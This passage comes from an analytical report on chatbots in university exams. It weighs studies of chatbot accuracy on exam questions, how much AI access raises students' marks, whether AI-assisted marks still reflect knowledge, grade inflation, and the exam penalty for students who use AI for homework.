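A subtler method is to change a detail in a familiar problem. Kelly and colleagues found that in 8% of wrong answers, the AI model had answered the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. But changing the assumptions of models taught in class didn't protect Serrano's midterm at Brown.

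### Does it help to set questions that chatbots get wrong?

Xiao and colleagues recommend using questions that are less vulnerable to chatbots, including diagrams of biological pathways, negatively worded conceptual questions ("which of these does not..."), complex numerical calculations and optimisation, and open-ended research problems.

Setting harder questions or using images might help an examiner in an unsupervised exam, but probably not for long. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) tested successive models on assignment questions in game theory. The models already scored close to full marks on the easy questions, and accuracy on the medium and hard ones rose as the models got stronger. Images are also becoming less of a problem for at least some models. On the everyday tasks in Kelly and colleagues' test, GPT-6.2 Astra was only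 8 points less consistent with images than with text alone, though three other models were about 45 points less consistent.

Examiners may also be unable to fill an exam with questions that chatbots get wrong. Four chatbots answered each question on the Iranian doctoral entrance papers in two languages, giving eight answers per question. All eight were wrong for only 6.5% of the questions and right for 48%.

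Adding a few chatbot-resistant questions to an ordinary exam paper doesn't lower a chatbot's mark much either. If it gets 95% on ordinary questions and 50% on resistant ones, and the resistant ones carry a fifth of the marks, it still gets 86% overall. In the Illinois course, for example, ChatGPT did poorly on the open-ended work and still finished less than three points below the class average.

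The bigger problem is that questions chatbots get wrong may be worse tests of students. Kelly and colleagues compared people's accuracy with models' accuracy across 19 types of task and found a correlation of −0.64, where −1 would be a perfectly reversed ranking. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were easy for people but among the models' weakest tasks. These were everyday puzzles, so the pattern may not hold for university subjects. But if it does, a thermodynamics exam full of cluttered pictures would lower chatbots' scores without showing which students understand the subject.

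Negative wording has a similar drawback, because a student can know the material and still miss the word "not". Long arithmetic partly tests stamina. If some students use a chatbot in the exam, the extra difficulty mainly affects those who don't.

Many open-ended problems are worth setting regardless of how well chatbots answer them. Melkior Ornik, who supervised the Illinois research, plans to add more of them and possibly some projects. In University of Illinois' *Using ChatGPT, students might pass a course, but with a cost*, he says he expects students to keep using ChatGPT for the simpler mathematics and wants the harder questions to make them think critically. That is a good reason to set harder questions, but they won't keep the exam secure for long. Gabay and colleagues recommend both open-ended questions and supervised tests, whose security doesn't depend on chatbots answering badly.

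### Average accuracy and reliability

A chatbot can have high average accuracy and still usually make at least one mistake in an exam. If it has a 97% chance of getting each of 40 questions right, it will make 40 × 0.03 = 1.2 errors on average. If the errors are also independent, meaning that a mistake on one question doesn't change the chance of a mistake on another, it has about a 30% chance (0.97^40) of making no errors and about a 99% chance of getting at least 36 questions right, a score of 90%.

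Small differences in average accuracy grow quickly when every answer must be right. In Kelly and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries. When a model had to get four closely related questions right four times each, the gap was 29.4 points. People make mistakes too, and a single person working without tools got 90.8% of the original questions right.

The independence assumption was fairly accurate in that test. If Gemini 4 Carbon's failures on related questions had been independent, it would have passed 77.4% of these groups of four, and it actually passed 80.5%. The assumption would probably fail more often in a real exam, because part (b) may need the answer to part (a), and one blurred photograph can cause errors across a whole page. If errors cluster, the average can still be 1.2, but more papers will be perfect and more will have many errors.

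Answers to real exam questions are unstable too. On the Iranian papers, the same chatbot answered between 14% and 20% of questions correctly in one language but not the other. These differences mostly cancelled out, so the total scores hardly changed. Some may be unrelated to language, since the researchers ran each version only once and a chatbot can give different answers to the same question. The dental review mentions a study in which ChatGPT-4's results dropped significantly when researchers tested it again months later.

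A chatbot's errors matter more because it gives students few clues about which answers are wrong. On the Iranian papers, GPT-5 took a median of 89 seconds over its wrong answers and 52 seconds over its right ones. But a slow response was not a reliable sign of error, because GPT-5 also took longer over questions with figures and got most of those right.

Asking a chatbot the same question again catches some errors. But in Kelly and colleagues' test, about half of the shortfall in reliability came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries. Asking a different chatbot may not help, because models tend to fail on the same questions. In one group of four near-identical spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one, with few failures on the other three.

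A missing answer can be more useful to a student than a wrong one. On the statistics questions, GPT-5 scored 67.1%, 11 points behind Grok 4.3, but it answered only 9.6% wrongly and gave no definite answer to the other 23.3%. Grok 4.3 answered every question and got 21.9% wrong. A student who knew some statistics could have worked out the questions GPT-5 left unanswered by hand, but would have had trouble telling Grok 4.3's 16 wrong answers from its 57 right ones.

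## How much do marks rise when students may use a chatbot in the exam?

Marks probably rise by less than the chatbots' own scores suggest, and sometimes not at all. A chatbot that scores 80% on a paper alone won't necessarily lift a student from 60% to 80%, because the student has to decide when to ask, word the question well and notice when the answer is wrong. Xiao and colleagues reported a 36% average rise in their bioprocess exams. But the best-controlled experiment so far, at Georgia Tech, found a gain on only one of two midterms, and its published figures for that midterm are inconsistent.

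This evidence is about students using a chatbot during a test, not for homework. Some of the tests were quizzes or exercises that researchers arranged, so students may have tried less hard than they would in an exam that decides a degree.

### The Georgia Tech experiment

In spring 2025 Nicoleta Serban taught a graduate course in time series analysis, the statistics of data recorded over time. With Tuba Ketenci and Joel Sokol, she ran a crossover experiment on the course's two midterms, published in May 2026 as *Students’ Use of Generative AI Tools in Multiple Choice Exams*. They assigned students to two groups at random, while keeping the mix of degree programmes similar. The 53 students in group 1 could use chatbots only on midterm 1, and the 59 in group 2 only on midterm 2. Everyone could use notes and course materials on both midterms, so the experiment compared notes plus a chatbot with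 notes alone.

The midterms had 26 and 25 multiple-choice questions. Some had more than one right answer, and several required students to interpret the output of a data analysis. Software monitored the exams and recorded each student's screen. The researchers disabled copy and paste, so students had to retype a question to give a chatbot the full text. For each question, three trained coders used the recordings to note which tools the student used, how often, and whether the student entered the question word for word, reworded it or asked about the general concept.

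On midterm 1, the two groups' median marks did not differ significantly (p = 0.25). If chatbot access made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one observed would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. On midterm 2, the group with chatbots had the higher median (p = 0.02). The article's main text doesn't give the medians, so readers can't tell from it how large the difference was.

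The other figures for midterm 2 don't fit this result well. According to the text, the AI group was also clearly ahead at the first quartile (the mark that a quarter of students fall below) and at the third (the mark that a quarter exceed), with confidence intervals that did not overlap. But the intervals in the article's own table do overlap:

| Midterm 2 | With chatbots | Without chatbots |
|---|---|---|
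| First quartile | 61.9 to 71.4 | 64.0 to 75.0 |
| Third quartile | 87.1 to 95.9 | 89.4 to 93.3 |

The AI group's interval for the first quartile is lower at both ends, the opposite of what the text reports. Someone may have swapped the columns, but swapping them back would fix only the direction, because the intervals would still overlap. The medians could differ even if the quartiles don't. But the article contradicts itself about the only exam where it found a benefit, so p = 0.02 is weak support for the claim that chatbots raised marks.

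The researchers also compared each student's two marks and found no effect of access, but this comparison could easily have missed a benefit. Both groups did significantly better on midterm 2, including Group 1, which had just lost its chatbots. Suppose midterm 2 was ten marks easier and a chatbot was worth four marks. Group 1 would rise by six marks (ten minus four) and Group 2 by fourteen, so both groups would improve even though the chatbot helped. To find the effect, you'd have to compare the two rises, and Serban and colleagues don't report that comparison. They rescaled the marks to allow for differences between the exams, but the rescaling can't have fully removed those differences if both groups still did better on midterm 2.

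Students who used chatbots more often or for longer did not get higher marks either, but struggling students may have used them more. Similarly, students in the AI group who frequently looked things up in the course materials tended to score lower on midterm 1, but this does not mean that reading the notes made them worse at statistics. Serban and colleagues interpret the link between course materials and marks as a sign that the materials are valuable, which is hard to reconcile with a negative correlation.

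### Was Group 2 better prepared?

Serban and colleagues think Group 2 gained more because it had time to learn from Group 1's experience and practise. In the abstract, they go further and write that access is associated with better scores "only when students are adequately prepared". The experiment didn't test this explanation, though it could be true. The researchers asked about students' experience with AI before midterm 1, when the two groups gave similar answers. They never measured how well students could write a prompt or check a reply, and nobody knows whether Group 2 practised.

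A small difference in ability between the groups would produce the same pattern. Suppose a chatbot adds four marks and Group 2 would beat Group 1 by three marks without it. On midterm 1, when Group 1 has the chatbots, the AI group leads by one mark (4 − 3). On midterm 2, when Group 2 has them, the AI group leads by seven (4 + 3). With about 55 students in each group, the researchers would probably miss the first lead and might well detect the second, even though the chatbot helped equally both times.

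Random assignment makes a large difference in ability between the groups unlikely, but it can't rule out a difference of three marks. More students left Group 1 than Group 2 before the end of the course. If the weaker students left, Group 1 would have ended up stronger, which would count against this explanation. The questions on midterm 2 may also have suited chatbots better. Preparation is a reasonable guess, but somebody should test it, perhaps by training half of a class before an exam in which everyone has access to a chatbot.

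### An open-book test in Hungary

An earlier and larger study, *The impact of ChatGPT on student performance in higher education* (Mike, Karsai and colleagues, 2024), found no improvement in scores. Its 304 volunteers, who were studying law, business informatics, or media and communication at Hungarian universities, took open-book tests. The researchers used a pre-test to form two similar groups, one that could use ChatGPT and one that relied on traditional methods such as Google. Each test had 30 questions, including true/false, multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank, and a browser extension recorded what students looked at.

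ChatGPT access made no significant difference to scores in law (p = 0.97) or informatics (p = 0.61). In communication, the group with ChatGPT may have done slightly worse (p = 0.052).

The law result is weak evidence about the effect of chatbots, because only 19% of the law students with access used ChatGPT. Even if it had added 20 points to each user's score, the group's average would have risen by less than four points. In communication, 28% used it. The informatics result is more useful because 65% used it, so a gain of 20 points per user would have raised that group's average by 13. ChatGPT doesn't seem to have helped the informatics students score higher than Google did.

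ChatGPT did help students finish sooner. After allowing for differences between the groups, Mike and colleagues attribute a saving of nearly six minutes to it in informatics. On an exam that most students can't finish, six extra minutes could be worth several marks. The comparison with Google suggests that a university that already allows web searches in an exam may add less help than it thinks by allowing a chatbot too, at least with the ChatGPT of a few years ago.

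### The law exams of 2023

The best-known evidence on who benefits comes from *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (Choi and Schwarcz, 2023), which tested students on law school exams with and without GPT-4, then the strongest model available. Students did significantly better with GPT-4 on simple multiple-choice questions but not on complex essays. Those at the bottom of the class improved a great deal, while those at the top did worse.

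Press reports differ on whether the changes in marks are percentage points or percentages. Practice Source reports an average gain of 29 percentage points, with a gain of 45 points for weak students and a loss of about 20 for the best. Legal Cheek's *High-flying law students perform worse in exams when using AI* gives the same numbers as percentages. A student who scored 40 without a chatbot would reach 85 with a 45-point gain but only 58 with a 45% gain.

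The design also exaggerates the contrast between weak and strong students. According to JD Journal, students first took their finals without AI, and then a selected group was trained in GPT-4 and sat another final. Some students with low marks on the first exam had a bad day, and some with high marks were lucky with the questions. On a second exam, the low marks would tend to rise and the high marks to fall even without GPT-4, an effect called regression to the mean. It can't easily explain a large rise in the average, but it probably accounts for some of the weak students' rise of 45 and some of the strong students' fall of 20.

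Schwarcz suggests a different reason for the top students' losses: students stop assessing an issue for themselves once somebody has framed it for them. Another of the study's results gives this some support. With the best prompts, GPT-4 alone scored higher than the average student who had access to it, so at least some of those students must have prompted it badly or overruled it when it was right.

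A later randomised trial used realistic legal tasks instead of exams. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) found that GPT-4 improved the quality of students' work only slightly and inconsistently but made them much faster, as in the Hungarian informatics test. Where quality improved, the least skilled students gained the most.

### Why weak students should gain more

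A simple model shows why this is likely. Suppose a student knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions, and a chatbot gets each question right with probability *a*. If the student uses the chatbot only when stuck, the expected score is

*k* + (1 − *k*)*a*

With a chatbot that is right 84% of the time, a student who would score 50% alone gets 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.84 = 92%. A student who would score 90% gets 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.84 = 98.4%. The gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 6.4.

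If they copy every answer instead, both score 84%, and the stronger student loses six points by using the chatbot. The top law students could lose marks this way without any change in how they think, just by trusting GPT-4 on questions they would have got right.

| Unaided score | Asks only when stuck (*a* = 84%) | Copies everything (*a* = 84%) | Asks only when stuck (*a* = 97%) | Copies everything (*a* = 97%) |
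|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92% | 84% | 98.5% | 97% |
| 90% | 98.4% | 84% | 99.7% | 97% |
| Gap | 6.4 points | 0 | 1.2 points | 0 |

Copying everything lowers a student's expected mark only if the chatbot is less accurate than the student. If the chatbot is 97% accurate, a student who would score 90% alone gains from copying too. The finding that top students do worse with AI may therefore be out of date for text-only multiple-choice papers, though it could still apply to papers full of diagrams.

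The formula assumes that the chatbot is just as likely to be right on the questions a student can't answer as on the rest. There is some evidence against this. Stamatakis, Gavali and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-based Chatbots Good Enough to Support Computer Science Students*, wrote 70 multiple-choice questions for a German master's course on visual data analysis and gave them to students and to four models. Three of the seven questions that students found hardest were also among the seven hardest for the models. Chance alone would produce fewer than one match on average. Two of the models were small, so the overlap might be smaller with a better chatbot. But if the chatbot's accuracy on the questions where students get stuck is only 60%, the 50% student gets 80%, the 90% student gets 96%, and the gap is 16 points instead of 6.4.

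The model also assumes that students always know when they're stuck, ask properly and copy the answer correctly. Students at Georgia Tech scored far below what it predicts. On midterm 1, the first quartile without chatbots was somewhere between 58.5 and 70, with a midpoint of about 64. Under the model, a chatbot that was right only 55% of the time, about the worst result in McGee and colleagues' statistics test, would raise a student from 64% to about 84%. The first quartile with chatbots was between 62.3 and 71.7.

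Having to retype questions may have put some students off using a chatbot, and some may hardly have used one. Others were probably wrong without knowing it. A student who has misunderstood how to test for a seasonal pattern doesn't feel stuck, so has no reason to ask the chatbot.

### Do students catch wrong answers?

Students often follow a chatbot's wrong answers, and they also fail to use many of its right ones. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (Zheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) studied 315 conversations that 182 students at Johns Hopkins University had with GPT-4 during short science, mathematics and economics quizzes in autumn 2023. GPT-4 gave wrong or contradictory information in 56 of the conversations, and students followed it in 30 of those.

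In 131 conversations, GPT-4 correctly answered the student's question and the student followed its advice, but in 66 of them the student still got the quiz question wrong. One student asked for the formula linking heat and entropy, and GPT-4 correctly said to divide the heat by the temperature. The student then divided by 20, apparently the temperature in Celsius, but the formula needs kelvin (293). In the score model, this student would have earned the mark.

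These counts are rough. GPT-4o did most of the labelling, and it agreed with human experts a little over 85% of the time. Students who followed wrong advice got the right answer more often (17 of 30) than those who ignored it (9 of 26), an odd result that suggests some of the labels are wrong. The students were also new to ChatGPT and tended to ask their own questions instead of pasting in the quiz question. If a student photographed the whole problem today, the chatbot would probably do the kelvin conversion as well, so the student would have less to misapply.

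Stamatakis and colleagues showed some students GPT-4o's answers and explanations next to each question, so they did not need to prompt it themselves. The researchers deliberately included questions that GPT-4o had got wrong. The students were volunteers doing an exercise in two courses.

| Course | GPT-4o alone | Students without its answers, first attempt (two groups) | Students shown its answers, first attempt |
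|---|---|---|---|
| Visual data analysis | 90% | 79% and 81% | 85% |
| Computer vision | 84% | 91% and 95% | 86% |

In both courses, the students who saw the chatbot's answers scored closer to the chatbot, so their marks were higher in the course where it was better than they were and lower where it was worse. A third group in each course took the test unaided and then again with the chatbot's answers. Its average rose from 81% to 85% in visual data analysis and fell from 95% to 94% in computer vision. The groups had only 9 to 16 students, and the researchers found no significant effects in their main statistical test. The results are therefore at most weak evidence, though they are consistent with the law exam results and the simple model.

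*AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) notes that the chatbot errors students report are mostly invented references and made-up facts, and argues that this is because students can look those up. Flawed reasoning tends to go unnoticed because spotting it takes knowledge of the subject. If that's right, students are least able to check a chatbot's answers on the questions where they need its help.

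Students can miss errors even when their only task is to find them. In a power engineering course described in *VArsity* (2025), 30 students looked for three mistakes in a solution by ChatGPT o1. Eleven found all three, and seven found none. One student solved the problem independently first, got the same wrong answer as ChatGPT, and didn't know how to proceed.

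## Does a mark earned with a chatbot still show what the student knows?

A mark earned with a chatbot doesn't reliably show what the student knows if the chatbot can do most of the exam by itself. In spring 2025, students on a course at Corvinus University of Budapest averaged about 76% on a final exam in which everyone could use AI. On a short test they took without AI just before the final, they seem to have known only a tenth to a fifth of the answers, and their marks on the final were a poor predictor of their scores on the short test.

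The short test was noisy, though, and the university had recently changed the rules. Elsewhere, grades in some courses that rely on homework have risen since ChatGPT appeared, but usually only slightly. The Corvinus results cover chatbot use in classes and exams, while most of the other evidence covers coursework and take-home exams.

### The Corvinus experiment

In *Impact of AI Tools on Learning Outcomes* (2025), Márton Benedek and Balázs Sziklai describe teaching operations research, the mathematics of planning things like delivery routes and production schedules, to business informatics students. From 2022/23, they let students use any online resource in exams, including chatbots. A year later, one student handed in answers to his own personalised exam along with answers to other students' exams and a lot of gibberish. He had pasted the program that generates the exam sheets into an AI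 tool and copied out the result without reading it.

In spring 2025 the two teachers randomly split each seminar group in half. One half could use chatbots in class and in exams. The other half, the offline group, took tests in a computer lab with no internet. Both halves could use notes and saved material. Students could refuse to let the researchers use their data, but they couldn't choose which half they were in.

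The course had two midterms worth 18 points each and a final worth 54. The remaining 10 points came from a true-or-false test on paper, which everyone took without AI just before the final. Benedek and Sziklai made it worth little, expecting the AI group to ignore it. They predicted that the offline group would score higher on it than the AI group, and that the offline group's scores would more closely match their other marks.

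To keep grades fair, everyone in the lower-scoring group received extra points equal to the difference between the two groups' averages. In an example from a Telex news report, translated in *A controversial artificial intelligence experiment in Hungary* (2025), one group averages 67 and the other 62, so a student in the second group who scored 46 gets 51. Students still had a reason to study, because in a group of 48, earning one more point would cut each member's compensation by only 1/48 of a point.

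But the compensation evened out average marks without evening out the effort students put in. Students told Telex that some classmates could pass with no effort while others studied for days. Scholarships and free tuition at Corvinus depend on average grades, so time saved in one course could help a student in another. If chatbots help weak students most, a flat bonus is also imprecise, because it gives weak students in the offline group less than a chatbot would have and gives strong students more.

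The ethics board and the student council had approved the experiment, but the protests grew. Members of the AI group allegedly mocked the offline students in online forums. About a dozen students went to the press, and one appealed to Hungary's State Secretary for Higher Education. The State Secretary wrote that the experiment might harm students' equal chances even with compensation, and that its goals didn't justify that risk.

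The university then merged the groups. A week before the exam period, it told students that everyone could use AI in the final and that they could discard their midterm marks. Benedek and Sziklai had wanted to ban AI for everyone, because some students could afford better chatbots than others. The legal department replied that the university needed to restore "the perception of equity". The teachers later arranged focus groups to hear students' grievances, but no students came.

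### The results

| Test | Who could use AI | AI group's average | Offline group's average | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First midterm (out of 18) | AI group | 12.64 | 10.93 | 0.015 |
| Second midterm (out of 18) | AI group | 11.51 | 5.93 | below 0.001 |
| True-or-false test (50 items) | Nobody | 30.08 | 27.71 | 0.011 |
| Final exam (out of 54) | Everyone | 40.48 | 41.53 | 0.734 |

The AI group led on both midterms, by a wide margin on the second. The lead disappeared once everyone had chatbots. The offline group went from 33% on the second midterm to 77% on the final. Some of that rise may have come from an easier exam or late revision, but the chatbots probably account for a lot of it.

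The AI group scored slightly higher on the true-or-false test, contrary to the first prediction. The merger makes this result hard to interpret. Offline students who had expected to take the final alone suddenly learned that they wouldn't have to, and many may have stopped studying. Using chatbots in class may also have helped the AI group a little.

### How many answers did the students know?

A student who knows nothing can expect to get 25 of 50 true-or-false items right, so a score of 30 is less impressive than it looks. Suppose a student knows *K* items and guesses the other 50 − *K*, getting half of those right. The expected score is *K* + (50 − *K*)/2, which rearranges to

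*K* = 2 × score − 50

For the AI group this gives 2 × 30.08 − 50, or about 10 items known. For the offline group it gives about 5.

Both groups knew something, although Benedek and Sziklai conclude that neither group's knowledge was significantly different from random guessing. Their conclusion would be reasonable for one student, because scores from pure guessing have a standard deviation of about 3.5, and roughly one guesser in ten would get 30 or more. But the average of 46 guessers would have a standard deviation of only about 0.5 (3.5/√46). The AI group's average is nearly ten of these smaller standard deviations above 25, the score expected from guessing, and the offline group's is more than five above.

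The same mistake also makes the students look better in one respect. Benedek and Sziklai's upper limit of 20 known items again applies to a single score, not an average. If the students had known 20 items on average, they would have averaged a score of about 35.

The correction depends on students guessing evenly whenever they don't know, and they may not have. The items came in sets of five, and one set asked for the cost of the cheapest network connecting all the points in a diagram. A student who used the right method but slipped in the arithmetic could get several of those items wrong and appear to know less than one who guessed. But some students ticked both "not more than 13" and "at least 15" for the same cost, which looks like guessing.

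### Did the marks track knowledge?

To test their second prediction, Benedek and Sziklai measured how well students' two midterm marks and final mark together predicted their true-or-false scores. The marks explained 14.5% of the variation in scores (R²) in the AI group and 25.3% in the offline group. A comparison of student rankings also showed a weaker link in the AI group, and the researchers consider the prediction confirmed.

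The difference between the groups is weak evidence. With so few students, three columns of random numbers would account for about 7% of the variation on average, and a gap of 11 percentage points could easily be chance. The separate marks don't fit the prediction neatly either, because the first midterm predicted the true-or-false score in the AI group, which took it with chatbots, but not in the offline group, which took it without them.

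The final is more informative, because both groups took it with AI on the same occasion as the paper test. The mark on the final did not add significantly to the prediction in either group. A student who scored 50 out of 54 on the final might have known very little operations research.

Guessing makes any mark look like a poor predictor of the true-or-false scores. If the number of items students knew had a standard deviation of 4, even a perfect measure of their knowledge would explain only about 29% of the variation in scores, and luck would account for the rest. So Benedek and Sziklai expect too much when they say that R² should be much higher if knowledge drove the marks.

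### The claimed fall of 20 to 40 percentage points

Benedek and Sziklai conclude that uncontrolled AI use probably cut students' knowledge by 20 to 40 percentage points compared with previous years. They reason that everyone who passed in those years knew at least half the material, whereas the 2025 students knew at most 40% and probably 20% or less.

There is no baseline for comparison because earlier classes never took the true-or-false test. They took exams with notes, and from 2022/23 with internet access, so they could score half marks without remembering half the course. The 2025 students also had little reason to prepare for the test, which was worth 10 points out of 100, since they could score zero on it and still get a top grade. The merger then removed the offline group's main reason to revise.

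Knowledge may well have fallen, because knowing only 5 to 10 items out of 50 is very poor for the end of a course. But the 20-to-40-point figure is closer to an informed guess than a measurement. The experiment also can't show how much of the ignorance came from AI, since the group with less access to it did worse. A much better comparison would have been a class that expected to take everything offline and then took the same paper test for a meaningful share of the grade.

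### Do unsupervised marks still match supervised ones?

If unsupervised marks reflect what students know, students who score well without supervision should also tend to score well with it. Researchers measure this with a correlation, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 is no linear relationship.

Before ChatGPT, students' marks in unsupervised online exams correlated moderately with their marks in supervised, in-person ones. In *Unproctored online exams provide meaningful assessment of student learning*, Chan and Ahn (2023) compared the same students' marks from in-person exams and from unsupervised online exams taken during the pandemic, and found a correlation of 0.59 across 18 courses. An earlier analysis that pooled studies of ability tests found a correlation of 0.58.

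Chan and Ahn took their result as a sign that cheating was perhaps uncommon. Newton (2023) objected in *The validity of unproctored online exams is undermined by cheating* that such exams are too insecure to be meaningful. A correlation can't settle this, because it would stay the same if every student gained ten marks by looking things up. Students in Chan and Ahn's study did score 0.4 standard deviations higher without supervision.

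Soon after chatbots arrived, *Cheat sites and artificial intelligence usage in online introductory physics courses* (2023) still found significant correlations between unsupervised work and a supervised final, even among the students who used outside resources most widely, though chatbots were much weaker then.

At Brown in 2026, the average mark halved between a take-home midterm and a supervised final. Topaz and Bahl (2026), in *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance*, calculated a correlation of only 0.06 between the two marks for the 59 students who took both exams. The midterm marks were bunched at the top, with 23 perfect scores in the released data, and bunching tends to weaken a correlation. But when Topaz and Bahl simulated classes with a harder final, exam nerves and marks bunched near the maximum, they still got correlations of roughly 0.4 to 0.7.

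Topaz and Bahl also shuffled the final marks at random among the students and found no detectable difference between the real pairing and the shuffled ones. If the correlation had been as strong as the innocent explanations predict, this test would have detected it more than 90% of the time. So the midterm marks were little or no help in predicting who would do well on the final. They point out that this could happen because the midterm answers weren't the students' own, or because the two exams tested very different things. The data also come from a single class that made the news because its marks looked odd, so the correlation of 0.06 is not an estimate for take-home exams in general.

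It is harder to tell whether homework marks still show what students know. *Synthetic Fluency and Epistemic Offloading in Undergraduate Mathematics* (Wang, Xia and Ye, 2025) studied three courses at Wenzhou-Kean University in China. Homework marks still partly predicted supervised exam marks in business calculus, but barely did in the more advanced courses. Handwritten homework was no more reliable than online homework. However, the advanced classes had only 25 to 30 students, and in a sample of 25, a true correlation of 0.5 could easily be measured as anything from 0.13 to 0.75. The study also had no marks from before 2022, so the link may always have been weak.

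In *Argus*, Racovan, May and colleagues (2026) scored six years of homework from a programming course at Purdue University for signs of AI use, such as code features the course hadn't taught. The scores had almost no correlation with supervised exam results in 2022 and 2023, but those figures aren't very informative because hardly any homework looked suspicious then. By 2026 the correlation was −0.54, meaning that students whose homework showed more signs of AI use tended to do worse in the exam.

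By contrast, *Ensuring Computer Science Learning in the AI Era* (2026) found practically no correlation (0.012) between how much students said they used AI and their scores on a written quiz about their first assignment. The course openly allowed AI, which may have changed how students used it, and the result relies on students reporting their own use accurately.

### Grade inflation since ChatGPT

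If students hand in better work without learning more, grades should rise most where chatbots can do the work. Chirikov (2026) tested this in *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, using more than 500,000 grades from a large public university in Texas. After ChatGPT's release, the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points more in courses with many writing and coding tasks than in courses with few.

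That headline figure compares a course made up entirely of writing and coding tasks with a course that has none. In the average course, these tasks made up about 24% of the total, so the implied rise is only about 3 points. Exposure to AI made no clear difference in courses that gave homework relatively little weight, but the effect was 16 points larger in courses that gave it more. If students had learned more, they should have done better in exam-based courses too, so Chirikov's explanation that AI did some of the homework is more convincing than a general improvement in learning.

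*Generative AI's Impact on Student Achievement and Implications for Worker Productivity* (Hausman, Rigbi and Weisburd, 2026) found a smaller shift at an Israeli university. In courses suited to AI, grades rose by about 0.6 to 1.3 points out of 100 and bunched closer together. Students' rankings in these courses also became less consistent with their rankings in courses based on exams and lab work. The change in rankings matters more than a one-point rise, since an employer can allow for a general rise in grades but can't easily correct how candidates are ranked.

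A third study is more reassuring. In *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026), Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues used University of Michigan records to study courses graded entirely on work that students could do with AI. They estimated that grades in these courses rose by between 0.01 and 0.07 points on a four-point scale, depending on how long the pandemic, which had disrupted grades just before ChatGPT arrived, continued to affect them. They could rule out a rise above 0.11, which is less than half the step from a B− to a B. They add that the Texas and Israeli effects are also small, and that the Israeli result loses statistical significance under the strictest comparisons.

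Zumel Dumlao and colleagues also checked whether grades still sorted students as before. Before the pandemic, an extra 100 points on the SAT, an American university admissions test, was associated with about 0.21 more grade points. This link didn't weaken detectably more in courses exposed to AI than in others. But the SAT measures general preparation before university. A student with an excellent SAT score could let a chatbot write every chemistry report, learn very little chemistry and still get an A, which would match the SAT score.

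All three studies use final course grades, which mix homework with exams and which lecturers may adjust to fit a curve. A small average rise could therefore hide a few courses where marks have become nearly meaningless, as may have happened with the take-home midterm at Brown.

### What could a mark earned with a chatbot certify?

An employer who gives new analysts a chatbot may care more about what they can do with it than without it. By that standard, an exam that bans chatbots tests an artificial situation. Hausman and colleagues argue that students now need both basic skills and skills specific to working with AI.

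Some evidence suggests that students' marks and knowledge can diverge. Students who had AI available in their introductory courses later scored 0.93 points higher, out of 100, in second-year courses where AI could help than a comparison group that had entered university earlier. They scored 0.51 points lower in courses where AI couldn't help, but that difference could be due to chance. The gain may not reflect skill, because these students probably also had better chatbots in their second year.

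A mark earned with a chatbot could certify that a student can use a named chatbot to produce, in three hours, a workable delivery schedule for a problem of a given difficulty. That is useful to know if the student made a difference to the result. The examiner can check this by giving the same paper to the chatbot alone. If it scores 75 and most of the class score between 73 and 78, the marks mainly reflect the chatbot's ability. In the law exams of 2023, GPT-4 alone, given the best prompts, scored higher than the average student using it, so an employer might get better work from the software without such a student.

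The mark should also be repeatable. If some students are better at working with AI, they should consistently score higher on AI-assisted exams. In the Corvinus results, Benedek and Sziklai mention that a statistic measuring the overlap between the midterm and final marks was close to 1, its minimum. A correlation of 0.5 between any two of those marks would have raised it to at least 1.33. "Close to 1" is imprecise, but it suggests that even the AI group's marks, all earned with chatbots, were only weakly correlated, so they may not have measured a stable skill.

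Better exam questions might help marks reflect what students know, even when they use a chatbot. In *An AI Teaching Assistant for Motion Picture Engineering* (2026), 43 students took three supervised open-book exams. They could use the course's own AI assistant in the second, which the teachers had designed so that the assistant couldn't simply supply the answers. The researchers compared scores across the three exams and concluded that the assistant did not compromise validity. But similar averages aren't enough to show this, because the assistant could change how students rank without changing the average.

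Examiners can also look at how students used the chatbot. *How to Design and Deliver Courses for Higher Education* (2023) describes an exam in which students handed in their ChatGPT conversations and the teacher scored each answer for how heavily the student had relied on the tool. If the conversations are complete, examiners can use them to tell a student who pasted in the question from one who challenged the reply.

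Even a good AI-assisted exam can't show that the student could do the work alone. It can show whether the student would notice a wrong answer only if the chatbot happens to give one or the examiner supplies one on purpose. An employer who wants someone to check a chatbot's delivery schedules, for example, would need to see how the student handles a schedule that sends two trucks to one warehouse and none to another.

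## Do students who use chatbots for coursework do worse in exams without them?

Students who let a chatbot do their coursework for them usually do worse in exams without it. Those who use one but still put in the time seem to do about as well as other students, and in a few experiments they did better.

All of this evidence comes from students who used chatbots for homework and practice, then took exams or tests without them.

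The largest study followed students in one Chinese county for two and a half years. It found such a large fall in exam marks that much of this section is about whether the result is credible.

### Homework and exam marks in a Chinese county

*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) combined 30 months of school records with a survey of 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 at nine schools in a county in central China. The share who reported using generative AI rose from almost nothing in 2022 to about 80% in June 2025. Students chose their own tools, mostly Chinese chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek.

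Students downloaded and submitted their weekly homework through a digital platform, so the researchers could see how long each assignment took. The researchers also had marks from monthly closed-book exams in seven or nine subjects, and from the provincial exams that decide entry to high school and university.

| Outcome | Time since first AI use | Estimated effect | In SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homework marks | 6 to 10 months | +18% | +1.9 |
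| Time per assignment | 6 to 10 months | −19 minutes, from 64 | |
| Monthly exams | 6 to 10 months | −20% | −1.4 |
| High school entrance exam | 2 years or more | −24% | −1.5 |
| University entrance exam | 2 years or more | −18% | −1.3 |

The percentages are relative to the average mark of students who hadn't started using AI. A fall of 20% therefore means a drop of one-fifth of that average, not 20 marks out of 100.

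Comparing users with non-users in a single month wouldn't prove much, because the two groups might always have been different. Strömberg and colleagues instead compared changes over time, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose some students first used a chatbot in October 2024, and their exam average went from 100 in September to 81 in March. Over the same months, students who never used one went from 100 to 101. The estimated effect is

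(81 − 100) − (101 − 100) = −20

Anything that moved both groups equally, such as an easier paper in March, cancels out.
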